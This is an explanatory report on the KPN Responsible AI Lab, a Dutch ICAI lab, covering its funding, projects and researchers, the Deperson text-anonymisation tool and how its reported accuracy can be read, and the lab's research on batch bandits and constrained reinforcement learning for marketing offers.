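# The KPN Responsible AI Lab and its research on AI for telecom customers and networks

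## What is the KPN Responsible AI Lab, and what did it set out to study?

The KPN Responsible AI Lab is a Dutch research lab in which doctoral students study questions from the telecom company KPN. It belongs to the Innovation Center for Artificial Intelligence (ICAI), a national network of labs that universities run jointly with companies or public bodies. Its academic home is the Jheronimus Academy of Data Science (JADS), which Eindhoven University of Technology and Tilburg University run together in 's-Hertogenbosch (Den Bosch). The lab's second academic partner is HU University of Applied Sciences Utrecht (HU).

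Responsible AI roughly means building and using artificial intelligence so that it is fair, respects privacy and the law, and stays understandable to the people it affects. KPN's short policy statement *Verantwoord gebruik van AI* (2025) describes it as six values, including transparency, fairness and the chance for employees to review a system's output.

### How an ICAI lab works

The University of Amsterdam and the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam initiated ICAI in 2018. The network has since grown to 49 labs, with 18 knowledge institutions and more than 145 other partners, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Responsible AI is created together*. Each lab has a partner from outside research. Esther Smit, ICAI's business manager, calls the labs demand-driven, meaning that a company or public body brings a problem and works with researchers to find scientific questions in it. The supermarket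 chain Ahold, for instance, works with ICAI researchers on logistics that waste less food.

At least five doctoral students then do the research, and they can spend part of their time at the partner organisation. This appeals to them because they can work with data that a company would normally keep to itself. In an early example from KPN's lab, *The Impact of Batch Learning in Stochastic Bandits* (Provodin, Gajane and colleagues, 2021) tested learning methods on KPN's records of three broadband sales campaigns.

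### What KPN wanted from it

KPN sells telephony, broadband and television to households and businesses, and gives other telecom providers access to its networks. It takes part in the lab through its CRM (customer relationship management) & Analytics department, which turns the company's data into reports and advice on how to serve customers better. This helps explain why the research plan focuses more on customers than on network infrastructure.

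Eindhoven University of Technology explains the motive most plainly in its description of SmartDATA, a JADS–KPN project. KPN already used basic machine learning in many parts of its business. More advanced methods need more data, but the company's privacy guidelines and outside regulation put some of its data off limits. The main regulation is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which since 2018 has governed how organisations may collect and use information about people. The description also lists commercial effectiveness and profitability among KPN's goals.

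The public launch had a different emphasis. In KPN's *Responsible application of Artificial Intelligence*, Winifred Andriessen, the company's director of advanced analytics, talked about added value for customers and society, and gave energy efficiency and the rollout of fibre-optic cable as examples. The two accounts are compatible, because a company that cannot use its data until it has dealt with privacy has a commercial reason to fund privacy research.

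SmartDATA is almost certainly the research project behind the lab, although Eindhoven's description of the project does not mention the lab by name. The two have the same partners and topics, and at least two researchers, Danil Provodin and Rastislav Hronský, belong to both.

### When it began and who pays

The lab most likely launched in 2020 or 2021. SmartDATA ran from 1 January 2020 to 31 December 2025, and KPN and JADS both announced the lab as a programme for "the next five years". By late 2021, Provodin and colleagues were crediting the lab with part of their funding. Neither announcement mentions HU, so it may have joined later.

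The lab's research has several funders. Provodin and colleagues acknowledge partial financing from the Dutch Research Council (NWO) and "the ICAI initiative in collaboration with KPN". *An Empirical Evaluation of Posterior Sampling for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Provodin, Gajane and colleagues, 2022), a paper on learning by trial and error within set limits, ends with the same acknowledgement. Henry Maathuis, a doctoral student at HU, writes in *Developing Meaningful Explanations for Machine Learning Models in the Telecom Domain* (2024) that KPN, JADS and HU all help fund his position. SmartDATA also has two project numbers from TKI-HTSM, a Dutch scheme for public-private research in high-tech industry.

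None of these acknowledgements gives an amount, so the split between public money and KPN's money is unknown. KPN's 2025 statement confirms only that the company invests in research through the lab.

### The plan: six students, six projects

The original plan called for six doctoral students to work for five years. Their main research question, according to ICAI's *KPN Responsible AI Lab*, was how to make deep learning "more transparent, robust, fair and sustainable" through simplification. Deep learning relies on neural networks with many layers and often millions of adjustable numbers, so it is hard to trace how one reached a particular output. A simpler model is easier to inspect and takes less energy to run, which is presumably what "sustainable" refers to. The partners wanted the work to produce guidelines for choosing a simplification method, along with measures for judging the result.

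Six projects addressed that question. The aims below are based on the project descriptions in the newest edition of ICAI's *KPN Responsible AI Lab*, from August 2026.

| Project | Aim |
|---|---|
| Transparency of machine learning: technical aspects | Algorithms that turn complex models into forms that people can understand and trust |
| Transparency of machine learning: legal aspects | Working out what the GDPR and other rules require of an explanation when AI drives a decision |
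| AI and data engineering for privacy | AI-based anonymisation that strips privacy-sensitive information out of valuable telecom data |
| Uplift modelling | Predicting which customers will respond best to a marketing offer |
| Personalised AI for Dutch text analytics | Better processing of Dutch text, by adding data on the behaviour and demographics of individual users |
| Streaming data in business | Finding the technology, business model and organisation that a firm needs to work with continuously arriving data |

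The main question fits the six projects only loosely. The technical transparency project directly addresses how to make complex models simpler, but this has little to do with uplift modelling or streaming data. By August 2026, ICAI had dropped the question from its description of the lab. It now describes the core theme as "privacy-aware and personalized AI for improved services", which fits the projects better.

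The two aims in that phrase are also in tension, because personalisation needs the information about individuals that privacy engineering tries to remove. One project in the table strips sensitive details from KPN's data, while another is meant to feed personal details into a language model. A lab can pursue both, for example by using different data for each, but the published plan does not explain how the students would reconcile them.

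### Who worked on what

Eric Postma, a professor at Tilburg University, is one of the lab's scientific directors. Five other researchers are publicly linked to the lab, but only Nemania Borovits can be firmly matched to a project in the table. In *The importance of privacy-focused engineering in AI modeling pipelines at KPN* (2024), he gives his subject as data engineering and AI for privacy, which is nearly the title of the third project. Borovits, a former software engineer, came to the Netherlands for a master's degree and stayed for the doctorate.

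The other four can be matched to projects only by guesswork, or not at all. JADS's *KPN Responsible AI Lab* lists Provodin as a doctoral candidate on the team but doesn't link him to a project. His papers deal with how a system should choose among options when it sees only part of the results, so uplift modelling is the nearest fit. Hronský spoke for the lab at an ICAI meeting about a cheaper and more open way to extract meaning from text than using large language models. That work is close to the Dutch text project, and closer than most of his colleagues' work to the original question about simplification.

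Maathuis studies how to explain a model's output to KPN's own staff. His project runs from September 2023 to August 2027, according to HU University of Applied Sciences Utrecht's *Developing Meaningful Explanations for Machine Learning Models in the Telecom Domain*, so he started well after the launch. Niels Scholten works on fairness, studying how to monitor and reduce bias in machine learning models. Nobody has a documented link to the legal transparency project.

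Provodin has finished his 165-page thesis, *Sequential Decision Making Under Complex Feedback*, which is dated 7 July 2025, according to Eindhoven University of Technology's *Danil Provodin*. The university granted the degree but classes the research as done elsewhere, which fits a doctorate based at JADS. It is the only completed thesis with a clear tie to the lab so far. In 2024, Maathuis planned to defend his thesis in 2027.

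### Where practice left the plan

Two of these five research lines don't clearly fit any of the six projects. Scholten's whole subject was fairness, which the main research question mentions but no project is devoted to. Maathuis wants operators to understand the model's predictions, so his work could count as an offshoot of technical transparency. But his first case was detecting broken cables from the alarms that network devices send out, and no project covers KPN's physical network.

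At the launch, Andriessen gave energy efficiency and fibre rollout as examples. Both are network engineering topics, and neither became a project. Some change is normal in a programme that sets its topics years ahead, especially in a demand-driven lab, because the partner's needs change while the students are working.

The streaming-data project was part of the plan, but no publication from it has come to light and no researcher is publicly connected to it. Streaming data are records that a system processes as they arrive, such as a continuous flow of network or customer events, rather than in stored batches. SmartDATA's description lists "How to deal with streaming data?" as one of its four main questions and warns that the change requires new organisation as well as new technology. Provodin's 2021 paper addresses a related problem by measuring what a learning system loses when customer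 responses reach it in groups instead of one by one. However, the paper is a mathematical study and does not cover the business models and organisational strategies that the project was supposed to examine.

### Research for a company, or work for it

Smit insists that students go to a partner's offices to understand their topic better, and that they don't work for the company. Parts of the record from KPN's lab support this. Neither of the two Provodin papers lists KPN as an author's affiliation, and Maathuis's three supervisors come from Tilburg University, JADS and Utrecht University.

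In an article ICAI published in November 2024, Scholten said that working closely with an industry partner means he can get caught up in "short-term 'consulting' work" at the expense of long-term research goals. For example, KPN was about to move its AI applications into a new governance environment, where data scientists would have to report on the risks of each one, and Scholten was going to advise them on fairness. He credited his supervisors, some academic and some from industry, with steering him back to his research.

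This is one student's experience, and he was positive about the lab overall, but his complaint carries some weight because a promotional article is unlikely to include an invented one. Borovits describes something similar without complaining: he worked with KPN's engineers, lawyers and privacy officers to build privacy measures into several of the company's AI systems. KPN's launch announcement had already promised that the research would lead to practical applications. In an endorsement on HU's project page, KPN also looks forward to results from Maathuis's project that will let it "fully implement" the transparency part of its AI governance rules.

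Smit's line is therefore hard to maintain in practice. Scholten says he finds his research questions where theory breaks down on real systems, which would be hard to see from outside the company. But working inside it also makes it easy for colleagues to come to him with urgent questions.

### Where the lab stands

On 14 November 2024 the lab's researchers and partners met at JADS in Den Bosch to present their work and discuss the lab's future. The programme, published as ICAI's *Spotlight* (2024), listed three research talks, by Borovits on privacy, Maathuis on explanation and Scholten on fairness. None was devoted to uplift modelling, Dutch text or streaming data. Smit then joined a round table on lessons learned, next steps and "possible funding", which suggests that the partners had not yet secured money for a second phase. No account of what they decided is public.

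SmartDATA ended on schedule at the end of 2025, and Eindhoven now lists it as finished. Maathuis's project runs twenty months longer. ICAI still lists the lab, with JADS, HU and KPN as equal partners, and gives no end date. It listed the lab under Den Bosch in October 2025 but under Tilburg by August 2026. ICAI gives no reason for the change, which may only reflect that Tilburg University, Postma's employer, is one of the two universities behind JADS. ICAI still describes all six projects in the present tense, including the one on streaming data.

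## How can KPN analyse customer conversations without exposing the customers?

Telecom companies can use software to transcribe calls to their help lines, and analysts can search thousands of these transcripts for common complaints. But callers also give their names, addresses, phone numbers and sometimes bank details, so an analyst who only wants to know why a router keeps failing may also read who owns it and where they live.

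The lab's best-documented method is Deperson, a program that removes personal identifiers from Dutch text before analysis. Borovits, Bardelloni, Tamburri and van den Heuvel presented it in 2023. As a proof of concept, they built it into an existing analysis system in the customer contact department of a "major Dutch Telco provider". That company is almost certainly KPN, because the team's code is in an account called kpnDataScienceLab and the code's documentation uses KPN customers as an example. It is not publicly known whether KPN still runs the program.

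### When is a text anonymous?

The GDPR covers "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", but it doesn't list the details that make someone identifiable, as van Toledo, van Dijk and Spruit note in *Dutch Named Entity Recognition and De-identification Methods for the Human Resource Domain* (2021). HIPAA, the American law on health records, lists eighteen kinds of such details, including names, phone numbers and vehicle serial numbers.

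A European company therefore has to ask whether anyone could still identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. If nobody could, the text is anonymous and the GDPR no longer applies to it. Removing the identifiers on a checklist isn't enough to establish this.

Replacing names with codes doesn't meet this test. If a company changes "Wietske" to "customer 4821" and keeps a list of the codes, anyone with the list can reverse the change. The GDPR calls this pseudonymisation and encourages it as a safeguard, but still treats the text as personal data. Deleting the names can also fail if the company keeps the original recordings, because the time of a call may be enough to match the text to its recording.

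Ordinary details can also identify someone when combined, according to PANELFIT's *Reducing the identification potential of data*, a data protection guide for researchers. Van Toledo and colleagues cite Netflix, which published viewing records without names for a competition. Narayanan and Shmatikov then showed how to identify users in those records. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (Pilán, Lison and colleagues, 2022) defines text anonymisation by its purpose, which is to stop a document from disclosing personal information, so deleting names is only part of the task.

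Because the legal test depends on available technology, it gets harder to pass as technology improves. A language model can compare the details in a transcript with public web pages much faster than a person can, so a text that was anonymous in 2023 may not be anonymous now. The law may also change. By March 2026, lawyers writing on Mondaq were discussing proposed amendments to the GDPR.

### How Deperson cleans a sentence

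Deperson keeps a list of harmless words and masks everything else, so it can block names that were never listed. Its developers first tried keeping a list of names and deleting every match, according to the documentation of *deperson*, a public version of the code. But that list missed unusual names and spellings, and they struggled to compile one that didn't also delete too many ordinary words.

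The list comes from the Dutch dictionary of Hunspell, an open-source spellchecker. The developers removed all proper names and generated the forms of the remaining words, such as plurals. They also added terms that aren't in the dictionary, such as "kpn" and "spotify". Dutch speakers can join words almost without limit, so no list can hold every compound. Deperson can therefore pass an unknown word to the spellchecker, which checks whether it is valid.

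Misspelt words are also missing from the dictionary. Deperson can correct common errors before it masks anything, but it uses only a fixed list, because a general autocorrect might turn a misspelt name into a readable one.

A second set of rules handles names that are also ordinary words. For example, Deperson treats "van der" plus the next word as a surname. It also masks anything on a short list of blocked words and phrases.

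This invented sentence illustrates the process: "Met Wietske van der Meer uit Urk, nummer 0612345678: de wifi in mijn vuurtoren hapert, en bij buurman Bakker ook." In English, it reads "This is Wietske van der Meer from Urk, number 0612345678: the wifi in my lighthouse keeps cutting out, and at my neighbour Bakker's too." The table shows the result of applying the documented rules by hand.

| Part of the sentence | What Deperson does | Result |
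|---|---|---|
| Wietske, Urk | Finds neither on the list of harmless words | Masked |
| 0612345678 | Finds no match on the list | Masked |
| van der Meer | Accepts each word at first ("meer" means "lake" or "more"), then recognises the surname pattern | Masked |
| wifi, hapert | Finds both on the list | Kept |
| vuurtoren | Finds the ordinary word for a lighthouse | Kept |
| Bakker | Finds the ordinary word for a baker | Kept, unless it is on the blocked list |

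An analyst could still count this as a wifi complaint, but the text also contains the neighbour's surname and narrows the caller down to the few people who have a lighthouse.

Spoken numbers are a more common problem. The developers designed the package mainly for chats, where people type digits. If speech recognition software writes a phone number as "nul zes een twee" (zero six one two), Deperson keeps every word because they are all in the dictionary. The developers list handling numbers written as words as a possible improvement. Borovits and his co-authors worked with call transcripts, so they may have used a version that already did this.

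### What an accuracy of 0.82 could mean

The 2023 team reports an accuracy of 0.82, but the abstract doesn't explain what the team counted, and the documentation of the public code contains no evaluation. Without that information, 0.82 could correspond to very different levels of protection.

It could be recall, the share of identifiers that Deperson caught. In that case, 180 of every 1,000 identifiers would remain. Van Toledo and colleagues studied 2,017 e-mails to the contact centre of a Dutch government personnel service and found an average of 6.69 identifying details in each. At a recall of 0.82, Deperson would catch all the details in a message with seven of them only about a quarter of the time (0.82⁷ ≈ 0.25), assuming that misses are independent.

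The figure could instead be the share of all words that Deperson handled correctly, and then it would be almost useless as a measure of privacy. The e-mails in the Dutch study averaged 133 words, so about 5% of the words were identifying, if each detail counts as one word. In 1,000 words, 50 would be identifying and 950 harmless, and a program that masked nothing would score 0.95. An accuracy of 0.82 allows 180 mistakes. Deperson could have caught every identifier and masked 180 harmless words, or it could have missed all 50 identifiers and masked 130 harmless words.

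A more favourable possibility is that 82% of transcripts had no identifiers left. With seven identifiers in each, Deperson would have to catch about 97% of them to achieve that.

Van Toledo and colleagues treat recall as the most important measure because a missed name does more harm than a needlessly masked word. Mozes and Kleinberg (2021) are stricter in *No Intruder, no Validity*. They point out that a single missed attribute can matter and argue that a proper test should include people who try to identify the person in the text.

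The accuracy figure doesn't support the conclusion by Borovits and his co-authors that companies can use Deperson to analyse customer data without the risk of breaking the GDPR. Transcripts that still contain names are personal data, so KPN needs a legal basis and a defined purpose for analysing them, as well as limits on storage and access.

KPN can lawfully analyse personal data if it meets the GDPR's conditions. The GDPR also requires companies to use no more personal data than they need, and removing most identifiers helps KPN comply. Deperson has not been shown to make transcripts anonymous, but it is a reasonable safeguard alongside other protections, such as restricted access and a ban on trying to identify callers.

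### Fixed rules or trained models?

The main alternative is named entity recognition, in which a model learns from labelled examples to spot names, places and organisations. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) calls it the primary automated method and cites a successful use on noisy call-centre transcripts.

Recent models can catch nearly all identifiers in some kinds of text. *Support Ticket Anonymization* (2025) compared several approaches on support requests to an industrial automation company. The best approach combined fixed patterns with several language models trained further on the company's kind of data, and caught more than 97% of identifiers. This result isn't directly comparable with Deperson's 0.82 because the texts differ and the measures may too.

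Results for Dutch were weaker in van Toledo and colleagues' older study. Their best combination found 94% of people's names but only 82% of locations. For words that reveal gender, such as "he" or "madam", the best tool was DEDUCE, a rule-based program for Dutch medical notes, and it found just 53%.

The two approaches make different mistakes. A trained model can use the word "buurman" (neighbour) to identify "Bakker" as a name here rather than the Dutch word for baker. But it may miss a strange or misspelt name that resembles nothing in its training data. Deperson would block such a name automatically, but it also deletes misspelt ordinary words and new product names. Its advantage is probably smaller on phone calls, because speech recognition software can turn an unusual name into familiar words that sound similar, and Deperson would let those through.

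Fixed rules need less computing power, since looking up a word is a simple operation. They are also easier to check, because a privacy officer can see exactly why a word was masked. Deperson includes a script that lists every word it would mask in a set of texts.

However, the rules need upkeep. DEDUCE's *Tutorial* says the tool is unlikely to remove all sensitive information unless users adapt it to their own data. A trained model needs labelled text, which takes a long time to produce, but KPN would need labelled transcripts in any case to measure how many identifiers each system misses.

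KPN could also combine the two, as the support-ticket researchers did. A word would then stay in the text only if it was on Deperson's list and the model didn't take it for a name. This would remove "Bakker" but probably not the lighthouse. A large language model could look for revealing details across a whole conversation, but it would have to read the original text, so KPN would need to run it on its own machines or trust a supplier with the data.

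Even a perfect tool would leave some privacy questions open. *The ‘Privacy’ in Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2026) cautions that focusing on whether people can be identified can distract from other harms. For instance, a company could use fully anonymous transcripts to learn which arguments stop unhappy customers from cancelling.

### Borovits's other privacy research

In 2024 Borovits said that he and his colleagues had published their work at highly ranked conferences and in leading journals, but he didn't name the papers. The bibliography page *Nemania Borovits* lists eight publications, including the Deperson paper, which appeared at a conference on service-oriented computing. The only journal article it lists, from 2022, is about finding mismatches between code and its descriptions, not about privacy. The page may be incomplete.

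Two workshop papers continue the privacy research. *Privacy Engineering in the Data Mesh* (Borovits, Kumara and colleagues, 2023) proposes a framework for companies in which each department manages its own data, instead of a central team controlling all of it. A 2024 paper is about federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. It addresses the problem that the data can differ greatly between participants.

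*Engineering Privacy in Practice*, a doctoral thesis from JADS dated 23 June 2026, covers both subjects again. It is almost certainly by Borovits, since it also covers a text anonymisation service and two of his Deperson co-authors supervised it. That would make it the lab's second completed thesis, after Provodin's.

The thesis presents a method that links a company's privacy documents to its software's source code, then measures whether the software collects too much or too little personal data for its stated purpose. This addresses a weakness of tools like Deperson, which only remove information after a company has collected it.

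Another of its studies is about synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones. It involved one telecom provider, which the abstract doesn't name, and two vendors that generated the data. The researchers built checks to stop original values from reappearing in the artificial records. They also measured how well the artificial records preserved the distributions and correlations in the real data, using a shuffled dataset as a baseline. For some questions, a company's analysts could then use artificial records instead of real ones.

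### Language models that know who is writing

The Dutch text analytics project that ICAI describes would instead add users' behavioural and demographic data to language models, which could make the models more accurate. CORDIS's *Incorporating Demographic Factors into Natural Language Processing Models* explains that most language technology treats language as uniform, although people speak differently to friends, colleagues and children. In Dutch, "ziek" normally means "ill", but a teenager may use it to mean "great". A model given the writer's age is more likely to distinguish a complaint from a compliment.

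However, KPN can add a customer's age or past purchases to a message only if a customer number or another link connects the message to the customer's file. While that link exists, the message is personal data, even if Deperson has masked every name.

Deleting the link afterwards may not be enough, because each added detail makes the writer easier to single out. The Netherlands has about 18 million people and roughly 4,000 four-digit postcode areas. Dividing the population by postcode area, two genders and eight age bands gives groups of about 280 people on average. Dividing those groups further by ten phone models and ten subscription types reduces the average to about three.

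KPN could reduce the risk by using broad categories, such as province instead of postcode. It could also delete records with a combination of details that too few people share, a method PANELFIT describes. But both methods remove some of the individual differences the project hoped to use, so the lab would have to measure whether the remaining detail still improved the model enough to justify the extra data.

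No known publication from the lab reports such a test. The closest known work is Hronský's cheaper, more open alternative to large language models. No public source connects it to customers' behaviour or demographics, and no known paper by him covers the planned method. His approach could still help with privacy, because KPN could more easily run a small, open system on its own computers and keep the transcripts in-house.

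## How can a company learn which customer should get which offer?

A company gains more by sending a discount to customers whose behaviour it will change than to those most likely to buy, many of whom would have paid full price anyway. This change is called the uplift, and for customers of a given kind it is the expected outcome with an offer minus the expected outcome without it.

Suppose one customer has a 30% chance of buying without an offer and a 32% chance with it, while another has a 5% chance without it and a 15% chance with it. A model that predicts purchases ranks the first customer higher, at 32% against 15%. An uplift model ranks the second higher, because the offer raises that customer's chance of buying by 10 percentage points and the first customer's by only 2. Among 1,000 customers of each kind, the offer brings in 20 extra sales from the first group and 100 from the second.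 In the first group, the company also gives a discount to about 300 people who would have bought without one.

Uplift can even be negative, for example when a sales call reminds a customer that their contract has run out and they can switch provider.

### Why past sales data can mislead

Nobody can observe the uplift for a single customer, because each customer either gets the offer or doesn't. A company has to compare groups, and the groups in its records often differ in more than whether they got the offer.

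A sales team with 1,000 customers of each kind from the example might send the offer to 900 of the first kind, who seem keen, and to only 100 of the second. About 303 of the 1,000 people with an offer would buy, compared with 75 of the 1,000 without one. The offer would seem to raise the share of customers who buy by about 23 percentage points, but its true average effect across all 2,000 customers is 6 points. The rest of the difference comes from the team's choice of customers.

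Analysts can correct this by comparing customers who seemed equally keen, but only if the records show how keen they seemed. If the sales team judged keenness from a phone call and wrote nothing down, more data of the same kind would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

ICAI says the lab's uplift project would apply Bayesian methods to such observational data, meaning records of what happened without a controlled experiment. A Bayesian method starts with a range of plausible values and narrows it as data come in. The range shows how uncertain an estimate is, which helps with small customer groups, but the method doesn't remove the bias from an unrecorded reason.

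Danil Provodin's papers, the lab's closest published work, instead study systems that learn by experiment. If a company chooses at random who gets an offer, the customers who get it and those who don't are alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded. But some customers get the worse offer while the company learns.

Four of these papers credit ICAI's collaboration with KPN, two on learning in batches and two on learning within limits. Provodin has also worked with other companies, on two papers that are not evidence about KPN. *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information* (Provodin, van den Akker and colleagues, 2024), which has two co-authors who work at Booking.com, studies information that is available when a model learns but not when it makes predictions. *Bandits for Sponsored Search Auctions Under Unknown Valuation Model* (Provodin, 2024) describes promising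 results from an advertising system at the fashion retailer Zalando.

### Learning while selling

Choosing offers by experiment is a bandit problem, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payoffs. The company sees only how a customer responds to the campaign it sent. It has to try campaigns it knows little about, but each trial may lose a sale that the best campaign so far would have brought in.

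Regret measures that loss. If the best campaign would have sold 500 subscriptions among 10,000 customers and the learning system sells 420, its regret is 80 subscriptions.

A bandit system can also account for uplift if one of its options is to send nothing. Suppose sending an offer costs 0.05 of what the company earns from a sale. The system should then learn to send the offer to the second customer in the example, whose chance of buying rises by 0.10, but not to the first, whose chance rises by only 0.02. Provodin's papers on KPN's three broadband campaigns don't mention a group of customers who received none of them. Without such a group, KPN can learn from the data which campaign sold best, but not how many customers would have bought anyway.

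Upper confidence bound (UCB) and Thompson sampling are two common methods for choosing which campaign to try. UCB adds a margin for uncertainty to each campaign's average result and picks the campaign with the highest total. Thompson sampling draws one plausible success rate for each campaign, based on the data so far, and picks the campaign with the highest drawn rate.

### What a company loses by learning in batches

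In the standard bandit problem, the system learns from each response before it makes the next choice. Companies can rarely do this because they send a campaign to thousands of people at once, customers take time to respond, and updating after every response takes computing power and engineering work, so the system receives responses in groups.

Provodin, Gajane and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Batch Learning in Stochastic Linear Bandits*, worked out limits on what this costs. Let R(n) be a method's regret after n customers when it learns from them one by one. With two options and batches of b customers, they proved that:

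R(n) < regret in batches ≤ b × R(n/b)

For example, suppose R(n) is the square root of n and the company has 10,000 customers in batches of 100. Learning from one customer at a time gives a regret of √10,000 = 100. Learning in batches gives a regret of more than 100 but at most 100 × √100 = 1,000.

The proof of the upper limit uses a hypothetical learner that makes the same choice 100 times and learns from only the first response. After 10,000 customers, it has learned as much as a one-by-one learner does from 100, and it has made every mistake 100 times. A real batch learner waits just as long but uses all 100 responses, so it should do at least as well.

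The possible increase in regret depends on how fast the original method learns. If R(n) were the natural logarithm of n, regret would be about 9 with one-by-one learning and up to 460 with batch learning, an increase of up to fiftyfold instead of tenfold.

These are worst cases. Provodin and colleagues cite earlier research in which delay adds to regret instead of multiplying it. If waiting for each batch added 100 in the square-root example, total regret would be 200, far below the limit of 1,000.

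### When the batch result holds

One of the two assumptions the two-option proof needs is that the method's average regret per customer keeps falling over time. Without this assumption, the upper limit could be lower than the regret of learning one by one.

The other assumption is that a method decides at least as well when it has chosen the best option more often in the past. This can fail. If a system has sent campaign A to 1,000 people and campaign B to none, it has no data on B, so UCB would try B next even if A is better. A system that had sent A to 900 people and B to 100 might already have enough data to choose A. Provodin and colleagues defend the assumption for histories in which the earlier choices were sensible.

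With three or more options, choosing the best one more often doesn't guarantee a higher average success rate. Suppose three campaigns succeed with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Sending the best to half the customers and the worst to the other half gives an average of 0.30. Sending the best to 40% and the middle one to 60% gives 0.44.

The 2021 workshop version left this case open. The revised version of September 2022 extends the same two limits to any finite number of options by making the system choose at random at first. The system then switches to the chosen method once it is confident that the method would pick the best option more often than chance. The extended result is weaker because it concerns worst-case regret and holds only with high probability. A further version covers infinitely many options under a stricter assumption.

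### Tests on simulations and KPN's campaigns

The researchers first simulated six situations with two, five or ten options. The best option had a success rate of 0.5, and the others had rates that were lower by either 0.1 or 0.02. Over 100 repetitions, regret rose with batch size, and it rose more for UCB than for Thompson sampling. This is likely because UCB makes the same choice for everyone in a batch, so one bad choice affects the whole group. Thompson sampling makes a new draw for each customer, which spreads the risk.

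They then used records of KPN's three campaigns from October 2019 to June 2020. The revised paper mentions only an "industrial partner", but the workshop version names KPN. Each customer had received a randomly chosen campaign, so the researchers could replay the records and count only the cases where a method's choice matched the campaign KPN had sent. If all three campaigns were equally likely, about a third of the records would count.

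Over 20 repetitions, a version of Thompson sampling that used customer information again lost less from batching than the matching version of UCB. Provodin and colleagues had already recommended randomized methods for companies that must learn in batches. To protect business information, they published only relative sales rates, so outsiders can't calculate how many subscriptions KPN would have lost with larger batches. The responses came from real customers, but the tested methods had not chosen any of the offers those customers received.

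### Adding limits

A standard bandit method assumes that today's offer doesn't affect how customers respond tomorrow. But someone who has had three sales calls this month may react badly to a fourth. Reinforcement learning can account for this by describing the current situation as a state, such as "three calls, no purchase", and learning how each action changes it.

Constrained reinforcement learning adds limits on how a goal can be reached. For example, a company could try to lose as few sales as possible while keeping the average number of calls below a maximum. The same mathematics can apply to a telecom network that must carry as much traffic as possible while keeping the average delay low.

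Provodin, Kaptein and Pechenizkiy (2024), in *Efficient Exploration in Average-Reward Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method for such problems called PSConRL. They presented it at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. It applies the idea behind Thompson sampling to a whole model of how one state leads to another. The states, actions and costs are known at the start, but the probabilities of moving between states are not. The method then repeats four steps:

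1. Draw one plausible set of probabilities, based on the data so far.
2. Search for the best policy in that model that stays within every limit.
3. Follow that policy if it exists. Otherwise, take the quickest route in the model to the state with the fewest visits.
4. Record what happens, and start again once the visits to some combination of state and action have doubled or the round has lasted longer than the previous one.

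Step 2 uses a linear program, a standard way to find the best solution when the goal and limits are weighted sums. Its unknowns are the shares of time the system spends on each action in each state. It minimises the main cost, keeps the average of every other cost within its limit, and requires the system to enter each state as often as it leaves.

These shares determine the policy. If the system should spend 15% of its time calling customers in a certain state and 5% waiting there, it calls with probability 0.75 whenever it is in that state.

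### What to do when no solution seems to exist

A drawn model may be wrong in a way that makes the limits look impossible to meet. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Provodin, Gajane and colleagues, 2023) described an earlier version of the method that acted at random in this case. Random actions can take a long time to reach remote states, so the 2024 version heads for the least-visited state.

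A two-state example illustrates why this matters. The system earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1 for every step in state A, and gets neither in state B. From B it always returns to A. In A it can either stay or try to leave, and an attempt to leave succeeds with probability 0.9. (The published description misprints two of these moves, but only this version fits the rest of the example.)

The average cost may not exceed 0.5275. Even a system that always tries to leave A spends 1/1.9, or about 0.526, of its time there, so the limit is barely achievable. The system doesn't know the 0.9 and has to estimate it. If it draws 0.7, the lowest possible cost appears to be 1/1.7, or about 0.588, which is above the limit, so the problem seems to have no solution.

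A rival method by Agarwal, Bai and Aggarwal then ignores the limit and stays in A to collect the reward. Staying gives no information about the chance of leaving, so the next draw is likely to be too low as well. PSConRL keeps trying to leave and so gathers the missing information. In simulations averaged over five runs, PSConRL learned the true probability and kept its average cost close to the limit, while the rival method never learned it and broke the limit by a wide margin.

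The competing method's guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it applies only when every policy eventually visits every state. The example shows that the method can fail when that condition isn't met, but not how often it would fail in practice.

### How strong is the guarantee?

Provodin and colleagues proved that the expected regret of PSConRL after T steps is at most of the order of D × S × √(A × T × log(AT)). S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and D, the diameter, is the expected number of steps the best route takes between the two states that are hardest to connect. The same bound applies to the main cost and to the amount by which the system exceeds each limit. Ignoring the logarithm, the bound only doubles when the number of steps quadruples, so the bound on the average loss per step falls over time.

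No method can guarantee regret below the order of √(D × S × A × T). PSConRL's regret bound therefore grows over time at nearly the best possible rate, but it is higher than this limit by a factor of about √(D × S), which is about 13 with 16 states and a diameter of 10. In 2024, it was still unknown whether this gap could be closed.

The paper's formula for regret adds up the amounts by which steps exceed the limit, but doesn't subtract the shortfalls on other steps. Taken literally, the formula means that regret would keep growing even for a perfect policy, because the policy's costs vary from step to step. In the proof sketch, high and low steps can cancel out, so the bound makes sense only for running totals.

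The guarantee also depends on several assumptions:

- **Every state is reachable from every other.** A customer who leaves KPN for good would break this, because no action leads back from "cancelled".
- **Some policy meets all the limits with room to spare.** The system doesn't need to know this policy in advance.
- **The true probabilities come from the range that the method starts with.** The bound is an average over that range, although the researchers expect it to hold more widely.

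The theorem also requires a very long run. With 16 states, four actions, a diameter of 10 and a margin of 0.1 below the limits, its condition is more than 100 trillion steps, if its unstated constant is about one. The method may work well much sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### Three tests on simulated grids

The researchers tested PSConRL on small maps where a simulated robot has to reach a goal. Provodin and colleagues had already used the same maps in a 2022 study. In Marsrover, the short route crosses dangerously steep ground. In Box, the robot may push a box into a corner and be unable to get it out. The best policy in each case mixes a fast route with a safe one to keep the average cost within the limit.

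| Test | What incurs a cost | Runs of PSConRL | Rival methods | Result for PSConRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marsrover, 4×4 | Entering steep ground | 50 | C-UCRL, UCRL-CMDP, FHA | Lowest regret |
| Marsrover, 8×8 | Entering steep ground | 30 | C-UCRL | Lowest regret |
| Box | Each step with the box in a corner | 30 | C-UCRL | Much lower regret |

On both Marsrover maps, PSConRL broke the limits about as little as C-UCRL, a cautious method that overestimates costs by design. UCRL-CMDP and FHA needed so much computation that the researchers ran them only on the smallest map, ten times each.

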